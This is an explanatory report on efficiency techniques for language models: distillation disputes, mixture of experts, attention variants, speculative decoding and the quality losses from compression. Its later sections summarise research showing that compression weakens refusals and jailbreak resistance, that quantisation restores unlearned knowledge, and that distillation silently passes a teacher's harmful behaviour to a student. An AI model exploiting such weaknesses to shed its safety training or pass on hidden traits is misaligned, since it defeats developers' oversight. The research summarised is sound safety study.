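Some recent uses of distillation reduce the computation a model needs to answer without making the model smaller. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights. The teacher was a version of the model that wrote shorter reasoning, and on-policy distillation trained the original model to do the same. The training used one machine with eight B200 GPUs and no reward for correct answers. LMSYS reports that the student maintained its performance. Each token a model leaves out saves a full decode step, so halving the length of its answers would save about as much decode time as doubling its decoding speed.

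Distillation can also restore abilities that a model has lost in further training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and ordinary chat, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 percent. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the score to 83 percent. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36 to 41 percent.

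Leading labs also "routinely" distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They rarely publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how much these versions save or how much of their quality comes from the teacher.

### The dispute over distilling rivals' models

A company can also use a competitor's model as the teacher. Closed models generally give customers text without the full token probabilities, so the main option is to fine-tune on that text. In the same post of February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this in violation of its terms. It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional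 committee that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers also face claims of training on other people's data without permission.

In June, Anthropic made a further accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes a former head of a SenseTime research institute who called such accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

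On 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese firms of distillation on an "industrial scale". They called distillation "the critical core" of these firms' model development in an advisory quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the claims had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that US developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Four of the firms, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

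The alleged 16 million exchanges are enough to matter, at 20 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used for its R1 students. But nobody can tell from the count alone what a company did with the exchanges or how much its models improved. Testing the "critical core" claim would require training comparable models with and without the disputed data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

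## Doing less computation for each token

Pruning, quantisation and distillation make a network smaller. A network can also stay large but use only some of its weights for each token, or read only some of the earlier text, though developers have to train it to do so. FlashAttention and speculative decoding speed up a model that is already trained, without changing its output.

### How a mixture of experts works

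Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which passes each token's list of numbers through two or three large matrices. In a dense model, these matrices hold most of the weights. A mixture of experts replaces them with many sets of matrices, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few experts for each token.

The router has a list of weights W_i and a constant b_i for every expert i. For a token whose numbers are x, it computes the score

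s_i = W_i · x + b_i

for each expert and keeps the k experts with the highest scores, in the definition given by *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025). It then converts those k scores into shares g_i, which add up to 1 in most models. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ g_i E_i(x), where E_i(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax function turns the top two scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x), and the other two experts don't run. The next layer has its own router and experts. Many models also have a shared expert that runs for every token.

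The router learns through the shares it gives the experts. If a larger share for expert 1 would have lowered the error, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens. Despite their name, the experts don't necessarily specialise in subjects. When the French developer Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no clear link between a text's topic and the experts the router chose.

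Without some correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router picks it more often, and the weights of the neglected experts go to waste. Uneven routing also slows the model down, because developers spread the experts over many GPUs, and all the GPUs wait for the one with the busiest expert.

The older remedy for uneven use of experts is a penalty in the training loss, but this can push the router away from the experts that would do best. DeepSeek's models instead add a correction to each expert's score, and training lowers the correction for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts run, and their shares of the output still come from the original scores. For V4, DeepSeek also adds a small penalty for extreme imbalance within one text. V4's first few layers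 choose experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's number in the vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model that also accepts images, describes separate corrections for text and images, since the total load can be balanced even when one expert gets most of the images.

### What Mistral Large 4 saves

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the model's weights on 29 October. The model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token, according to Mistral (2026). Gerke, in *Large 4*, had reported about 49 billion active weights at the time of the preview. Running the model takes about 104 billion FLOP per token, roughly a twentieth of the 2.1 trillion needed for a dense model of the same size.

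Using only a few experts for each token doesn't reduce storage, because any expert might be needed for the next token. At 16 bits, Mistral Large 4's weights take up 2.1 TB, enough to fill 27 H100s. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each token uses 4 of 128 experts plus one shared expert, and all the examples in Mistral's documentation run on eight GPUs. If the experts are all the same size, these numbers imply that only about 12 billion weights are outside them.

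For a single user, the GPUs also need to read only the active weights, about 104 GB per token at 16 bits. With more users, the amount they read grows quickly because different tokens need different experts. If routing is even and random, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 82 of the 128 experts in each layer, and the GPUs read roughly 1.4 TB. Batching 32 users therefore reduces the amount read per token by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 32 in a dense model.

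Getting the full benefit takes very large batches. With a dense model that has 16-bit weights, an H100 becomes limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth at about 300 tokens per pass. In Mistral Large 4, each routed expert processes only one token in 32, so it takes about 9,500 tokens to reach the same point. A company with heavy traffic can fill batches that large by spreading the experts over many GPUs, but someone running the model for a small office can't, and would get far less out of the hardware.

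### How many dense weights a sparse model is worth

A sparse model with 1.05 trillion weights, 52 billion of them active, should perform better than a dense model with 52 billion weights and worse than a dense one with 1.05 trillion. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion weights to find out where sparse models fall in this range (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). They measured efficiency leverage, which is the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the computation a sparse model needs to reach the same loss.

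In their main experiment they kept the arithmetic per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell with every increase, even for the sparsest models, which ran 0.8 percent of their experts for each token. Splitting the experts into more, smaller ones also lowered the loss up to a point, then raised it again.

The saving also grew with the training budget. At 10²² FLOP, with experts of the best size, their fitted formula comes to roughly

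leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^−0.65,

where A is the share of experts that run. For A = 3.1 percent this gives a factor of about 7. Doubling the number of stored experts halves A but raises the factor only to about 9, and even an unlimited number of experts would bring it to no more than about 14. Most of the experiments used less than a thirtieth of that budget, so the formula relies on extending the trend.

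To test one prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, although the sparse model used a seventh of the computation. The sparse model averaged 45.5 percent on their benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but the gaps on some benchmarks were much larger. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, while on the coding test HumanEval-Plus the sparse model led by 51.8 to 35.4. The sparse model also needs nearly three times as much memory.

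Practitioners sometimes estimate the size of the dense model that would perform as well as a sparse one by multiplying the sparse model's total weights by its active weights and taking the square root of the product. For DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion weights and 2.8 billion active, the rule gives 6.7 billion, close to the 7-billion-weight dense model that it matched. For the Ant Group model, the rule gives 3.9 billion, but that model matched a dense model with 6.1 billion weights. For Mistral Large 4, it gives about 230 billion, which nobody has checked against a dense model of that size.

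Studies disagree about whether sparse models keep their advantage over dense models at larger scales. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage fades as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the study's fixed amount of training data, because sparse models learn more slowly at first and need more tokens to outperform dense ones. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when extra experts change only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent. This matters for forecasts because sparsity would then save the same factor at every budget instead of a growing one.

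The need for more tokens could itself become a limit. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which compares dense and sparse models with up to 1 billion active weights, reports that mixtures of experts overfit more when training repeats data. A developer running out of good text may therefore save less than the scaling studies suggest. These studies also count FLOP rather than time, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, so they leave out the time GPUs spend sending tokens to experts on other GPUs.

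### Latent attention and a smaller cache

A mixture of experts does not change the attention step. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. The KV cache is often the more immediate problem. A batch of 9,500 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would need over 12 TB of cache in Llama 3 70B's format, several times the size of Mistral Large 4's weights.

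DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its V2 model in May 2024. Instead of a key and a value for each head, the model stores one short list of numbers for each token, called the latent c. It computes c by multiplying the token's numbers by a narrow matrix. Each head has its own matrix, U, that can rebuild its key from c as Uc, and another that can rebuild its value.

Rebuilding every key for every new token would take far too much work, but the model can avoid it. Attention needs only the product of the query q with each key, and

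qᵀ(Uc) = (Uᵀq)ᵀc.

So the model multiplies the query by Uᵀ once and compares the result directly with the stored latents. Similarly, it combines the latents before applying the value matrix to the sum. Models usually encode a token's position by rotating its key by an amount that depends on the position, which would prevent this shortcut. DeepSeek therefore stores a short extra key that carries the position.

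In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the position key has 64. Over 61 layers, the cache takes about 70 kB per token at 16 bits, compared with 328 kB for Llama 3 70B. Storing separate keys and values for all of V3's 128 heads would take 57 times as much space as storing the latent and position key. Quality doesn't seem to suffer. In a comparison DeepSeek published alongside V2, a large model with latent attention scored 59.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and one with ordinary attention scored 57.5. The latent-attention model's cache was 4 percent the size of the other model's.

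Comparing a query with a latent takes more arithmetic than comparing it with an ordinary key, because the latent is longer. During decode, the extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile. In Llama 3 70B, attention does about 8 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. In V3, all 128 heads use the same latent, which raises the ratio to about 240 FLOP per byte, close to the roofline's corner on an H100.

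### Reading only some of the earlier tokens

Latent attention shrinks each token's entry in the cache, but the model still reads every entry for each new token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a form of sparse attention that reads at most 2,048 entries. On a text of 128K tokens, that is one entry in 64.

A small component called the lightning indexer chooses the entries. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it computes

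I = Σ_j w_j × max(0, q_j · k_s).

Here the q_j are a few short queries and the w_j are their weights, both made from the current token, and k_s is a short key made from the earlier token. The model then applies its normal attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but it has few heads and works in 8 bits, so each comparison takes much less computation.

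DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze all the other weights and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how the full attention was distributed across tokens, by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, so that the other weights could adapt.

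The two models performed about equally on standard benchmarks and in a public ranking based on users' votes. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse version scored four points higher. The comparison is fairly clean because sparse attention was the only change to the architecture, but the extra training may have made up for a small loss in quality. DeepSeek measured lower costs on long texts on its own H800 GPUs. It also cut its prices by more than half when it released an experimental version in September 2025, though that is only indirect evidence of lower costs.

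On very long texts, the indexer becomes the bottleneck. If scoring a token took a tenth as much computation as attending to it, the two steps would take the same amount of computation at about 20,000 tokens, and at a million tokens scoring would take nearly 50 times as much as attention. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer repeats the scoring, and proposes letting layers reuse each other's selections.

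DeepSeek's 2026 models reduce both the indexer's work and the cache. V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before it selects among them. Some layers merge much longer stretches of text and then attend to all the merged entries. A sliding window keeps the most recent tokens unmerged. DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of V3.2's cache, even though V4-Pro has more active weights.

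V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, goes further. Some of its layers use the cache entries of an earlier layer, and others use its selection as well. It also stores the entries in 4 bits. The table gives the part of the cache that grows with the text:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 (67 billion weights) | 389 kB | 389 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 kB | 328 GB |
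| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 kB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB |

The first three models can't handle texts of a million tokens, so their totals only show the scale. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation to write a token in a text of a million tokens than in one of 4,000.

The same model also does less work in prefill, using 8 billion weights per token compared with 16 billion in decode. Normally, every prompt token passes through every layer, because each layer computes its keys and values from its own input. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 of the 40 layers compute their keys and values from the output of layer 20, except those for sliding-window attention. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop after layer 20. This suits agents, which read long files and tool outputs and write comparatively little.

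It is hard to tell how much these savings reduce quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports better overall results than V4-Flash, but the newer model has nearly twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Its scores show that a strong model can run on a tiny cache, but the same model might do better with a larger one.

### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention doesn't keep a cache that grows with the text. Each head has a table of numbers S, and when it reads a token with key k and value v it updates the table:

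S ← S + v kᵀ.

The model looks something up by multiplying the table S by a query q. If q matches one stored key of length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the result is exactly the value stored with that key. The work per token doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the total work grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

For keys and values of 128 numbers each, the table holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache holds for 64 tokens. A space with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other, so once a head has stored more than 128 tokens, its lookups start to mix values. Newer versions let older values fade, and subtract whatever the table already returns for a key before storing a new value. These changes help the model use the table better but don't make it larger.

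Most developers therefore combine the two types. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and the Qwen3.5 models (2026) use linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) has the same ratio, with latent attention in the fourth layer. Only a quarter of the layers need a growing cache, so the cache is up to 75 percent smaller, and Moonshot reported up to six times the decoding throughput at one million tokens. The hybrid also scored higher on most tests than a version with latent attention in every layer, which Moonshot trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

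MiniMax, however, returned to full attention for its M2 model that same month, after using linear attention in seven of every eight layers of M1. Its researchers explained that their hybrids had looked as good as full attention on common benchmarks, but larger versions were clearly weaker at complex multi-step reasoning. M1 had relatively few full-attention layers and an older kind of linear attention, so the Qwen and Kimi designs may not have the same weakness. Still, MiniMax's experience means that good scores in small trials are weak evidence for a hybrid.

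### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention without writing the full table of scores to memory. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that table would take 134 MB per head at 16 bits. For each query, attention turns the scores s_j of all earlier tokens into weights proportional to exp(s_j), then averages the values v_j with those weights.

In the method that Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, each chunk of tokens is small enough for the fast memory inside the chip. Call the running maximum m, the running sum ℓ and the running result o. Subtracting m from every score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. When a chunk contains a new largest score m′, the kernel rescales what it has and adds the new terms:

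ℓ ← e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

o ← e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

After the last chunk, the answer is o/ℓ. For example, if the first chunk has scores of 2 and 1 and values of 10 and 20, then m = 2, ℓ = 1.37 and o = 17.4. A second chunk with a score of 4 and a value of 30 raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies ℓ and o by e^(−2), or 0.135, then adds 1 to ℓ and 30 to o. This gives o/ℓ = 32.3/1.185, or 27.3, the same as computing all three weights together.

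On an A100, FlashAttention cut memory traffic for the attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 model from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, making it nearly six times as fast, even though the arithmetic went up by 13 percent because the backward pass computes the scores again instead of reading them from memory. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the sequence length. FlashAttention also helps training and prefill much more than decode, where each new token has only one row of scores and reading the cache takes most of the time.

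### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up token generation by using arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. For a single user, checking five tokens takes a dense model about as long as writing one, because the GPU has to read all the weights once either way.

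The check has to leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to token x. The draft model picks x at random according to q. The software accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so it always keeps a token if p(x) is at least as large as q(x). After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

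Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draft model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft model proposes the first token too often, so the software keeps it only five times out of seven, which lowers its probability to 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The software always keeps the second and third tokens, so their probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.1. It rejects the draft with the remaining probability of 0.2, and then picks the second or third token with equal chances, adding 0.1 to each. Their totals become 0.3 and 0.2, the same as in the large model.

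The same holds for any p and q. The probability that a token x is drafted and accepted is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these terms, which equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. Replacements therefore add max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the probability of x, which brings its total to p(x). A poor draft model makes the method slower but can't make the text worse, apart from small rounding differences.

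If the software accepts each token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has g tokens, one check yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. The 1 is there because every check produces one token from the large model itself, either a replacement or, if the whole draft survives, the token that follows it. For a = 0.8 and g = 4, the average is about 3.4. The draft takes time as well. If each draft token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large model, the speedup is 3.4/1.2, or 2.8.

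A better draft model can give a smaller speedup because it takes longer to run. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, who introduced this form of the method at Google in 2022, tested it on translation with T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. A draft model with 77 million weights had 75 percent of its tokens accepted and made T5-XXL 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million weights had 82 percent accepted but made T5-XXL only 1.7 times as fast.

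The gain disappears in large batches because the arithmetic circuits are no longer idle. With four draft tokens, the large model processes five tokens per user in each pass, so a dense model with 16-bit weights on H100s reaches the roofline's corner at about 60 users instead of 300. Beyond that, checks take longer as the batch grows. At around 200 users the speedup would be gone even if drafting took no time, and at 300 the method would produce text a third more slowly than ordinary decoding. Long texts are an exception, because the GPU can read a user's cache once for all five tokens. MagicDec, a 2024 study, measured speedups of up to two times for batches of 32 to 256 users with long texts.

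Small batches can also be a problem in a mixture of experts. Checking five tokens at once in Mistral Large 4 would use about 19 routed experts per layer if routing were random, compared with 4 for a single token. One check would then read 3.3 times as many weights as an ordinary step and yield 3.4 tokens, which leaves almost no gain. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, so the real gain is probably larger. With a hundred users, the GPUs already read nearly every expert in each pass, so checking extra tokens adds little reading. A sparse model should therefore gain most in medium-sized batches.

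Developers now often supply the draft model themselves. Mistral publishes one for Mistral Large 3, a mixture of experts with 675 billion weights, and recommends drafting three tokens at a time. DeepSeek-V3 came with an extra module that predicts one further token. DeepSeek reported that the large model accepted 85 to 90 percent of these predictions, which made decoding 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per check that the formula gives. V4.1-Flash replaces the module with DSpark, a separately trained draft model that uses its confidence in the draft to adjust how much the large model has to check.

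## What compressed models lose, and how small they can get

Developers have mostly used perplexity and average accuracy on multiple-choice questions to show that pruned, quantised and distilled models keep their quality, but other tests reveal more damage.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantisation schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers were "flips", which changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

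The two kinds of flip nearly cancel out because, as Dutta and colleagues explain, noise changes a model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Models tend to have a small margin, the gap in probability between their first and second choices, on questions they get wrong. In Llama 2 70B Chat, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of the right answers on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them. It would also change 53 of its 400 wrong answers, and about a third of those would become right by luck. Accuracy would fall by only about one point, although nearly 50 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

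This may not matter if users ask questions like those in the benchmark. But when Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended conversations, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, had earlier studied how the errors of pruned image classifiers are spread across classes. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each level of pruning. Removing half of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.68 to 75.87 percent, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. With 90 percent of the weights removed, accuracy was 72.60 percent and 637 classes differed significantly. About 50 classes would pass the statistical test by chance, and 16-bit rounding, which barely affected accuracy, gave 58, so the effect of removing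 half the weights is real but smaller than the count of 170 suggests.

The images that pruned networks labelled differently were already hard for the intact networks, which got only about 40 percent of them right. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. But 20 percent of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9 percent of the others, so some of the apparent forgetting comes from faults in the benchmark.

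### Knowledge, reasoning and other languages

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven techniques for compressing language models on more than 40 datasets: Wanda and SparseGPT for pruning, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant for quantisation, and Minitron and Low-Rank Clone for distillation. Low-Rank Clone gradually compresses the teacher's weights into a smaller student during training, whereas Minitron removes parts of the network first. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of the uncompressed model's.

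| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Languages and bias | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda (50% zeros) | 84 | 40 | 68 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT (50% zeros) | 86 | 48 | 74 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ (4-bit weights) | 100 | 81 | 90 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ (4-bit weights) | 100 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 97 | 88 | 82 | 96 |
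| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron (narrower layers) | 95 | 61 | 65 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron (fewer layers) | 92 | 47 | 66 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda (50% zeros) | 90 | 79 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ (4-bit weights) | 99 | 99 | 96 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 57 | 94 | 91 |

Quantisation does the least damage. Minitron's models run faster, but von Rad and colleagues estimate that retraining them took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs, while the quantisation methods took less than 20 minutes. The instruction-following scores are the least certain, because that test has only 300 prompts and the uncompressed Llama passed 28 percent of them.

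Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual recall but harms reasoning. The format of the tests exaggerates this contrast. The knowledge score comes from six multiple-choice benchmarks, on which random guessing would get about 47 percent of Llama's score. Pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 61.4 to 40.6 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the pruned model had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where a model has to work out a number, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 19.5 percent.

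UNICOMP also includes four sets of questions that models answer from their own knowledge. On these, the narrower Minitron kept only 42 percent of Llama's score, compared with 95 percent on the knowledge benchmarks. Wanda kept 66 percent and AWQ 93 percent. Each set has only 100 questions, and one requires combining several facts, so part of the loss may be in reasoning. Still, the evidence that factual recall survives is much stronger for 4-bit weights than for heavy pruning.

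Testing a compressed model only in English can miss larger losses in other languages. On translated MMLU questions, the narrower Minitron lost 5.5 points in English and 17 in both German and Arabic. Losses were not consistently larger in languages with little training text.

Larger models lose less accuracy when compressed. Pruning with Wanda cut Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K score from 41 to 5 percent, but Qwen3-14B's only from 89 to 79 percent. Quantizing to 4 bits with GPTQ cut the smaller model's score to 34 percent and the larger model's to 87 percent.

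Some of the damage to reasoning comes from the sample text used for pruning. SparseGPT normally uses web text to decide which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55.0 percent. Some of those questions came from GSM8K's training set, which probably helped. With AWQ, the same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 80 to 55 percent.

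### Longer reasoning after quantisation

Compression can make a reasoning model write longer working before it answers, so the model can take longer to finish even if it produces each token faster. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Qwen3-4B on the reasoning benchmark BBH. The 16-bit model took 285 seconds and the 4-bit version took 292, even though the 4-bit kernel produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

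How much longer the reasoning becomes depends on the compression method. Across six benchmarks, rounding Qwen3-4B's weights to the nearest 4-bit value made its reasoning 42 percent longer on average, while GPTQ added only 12 percent and AWQ 8 percent. With those two methods, most of the speedup should usually remain. At 3 bits, GPTQ added 49 percent and AWQ 276 percent. Lian and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely token, which is known to encourage repetition, and they used at most 100 questions per benchmark.

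*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem when tokens are sampled at random, as is normal for these models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using AWQ to quantise the smallest model tested, the 1.5-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1, to 3 bits lowered its accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and lengthened its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Quantising to 4 bits did little harm, and a 14-billion-weight student lost only 4 points on average at 3 bits.

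In 139 of its 265 errors, the quantised model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The 16-bit model did this in 19 of its 72 errors. Other errors rose from 53 to 126, so the quantised model had become worse at mathematics as well as at stopping once it had the right answer. It also wrote four times as much, which gave it more chances to reach the right answer by accident.

Lotfi and colleagues then compared the two models' predictions at every position. The predictions differed most where the 16-bit model was already uncertain, often at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning, and least on mathematical symbols. As a remedy, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 such words. This shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average and mostly preserved or improved accuracy.

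Better quantisation can also prevent much of the accuracy loss and the lengthening of reasoning. Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise Qwen3-4B to 3 bits, calibrating it on the model's own mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text. This raised average accuracy from 28 to 65 percent and shortened the reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Training the model with the rounding in place raised accuracy to 68 percent and cut the reasoning to 9,500 tokens, close to the 16-bit model's 73 percent and 8,500 tokens.

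### Refusals after compression

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and capability benchmarks don't show whether this training survives compression. In UNICOMP, the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B refused 87 percent of such requests, and its three quantised versions refused 87 to 89 percent. With half the weights removed, the rate was 80 percent for SparseGPT and 78 percent for Wanda, and the stricter 2:4 pattern lowered it to 68 and 60 percent. The two Minitron models refused only 36 percent. That may have little to do with their size, because NVIDIA published them without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

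The combined safety score obscures some of these losses. Wanda's 2:4 version kept 96 percent of Llama's score even though it refused far fewer harmful requests. The score also counts resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and avoidance of needless refusals, and both improved.

The jailbreak results look more alarming, but they need an independent check. GPTQ reduced Llama's resistance from 87 to 37 percent, and three compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B fell to 35 percent. The classifier that graded these answers agreed with human judgement in only 8 of 13 jailbreak cases. Both intact models also scored exactly 86.97, and all three compressed Qwen versions scored exactly 35.00, which would be surprising for separate measurements.

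Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much of its ability a model kept and its safety score. The correlations for fairness and privacy were weak, at 0.36 and 0.33. With so few combinations, a moderate relationship could go unnoticed, but measuring ability is a poor substitute for testing safety directly.

Quantisation can also reverse training that changed the weights only slightly, because the old and new values often round to the same code. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models after attempts to make them forget copyrighted or private text. With methods designed to also preserve general ability, the models retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantisation. Refusal training might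 be vulnerable in the same way, although the steady refusal rates of UNICOMP's quantised models suggest that it usually survives.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can also add behaviour that nobody intended. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had learned to give harmful answers. A model trained only on its filtered numbers gave such answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from normal models.

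The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. It generally disappeared when they came from different model families. A short calculation shows why. Let d be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

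dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

The Qwen and Llama students of DeepSeek-R1 should therefore be at little risk of this effect, though they can still copy traits that are visible in the text. The risk is higher when a developer distils one version of a model into another. Students that inherit their teacher's weights through pruning may also be at risk, but Cloud and colleagues did not test them.

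### What tests of a compressed model can catch

Large, common losses are easy to detect if the tests resemble the intended use, but detecting small ones takes many questions. If compression flips 5 percent of answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.05/n) for n questions. With 1,000 questions that is 0.7 points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. With about 2,000 questions, the same drop would be twice the standard error. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model gets stuck in a loop once in 1,000 answers, a test of 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of missing it.

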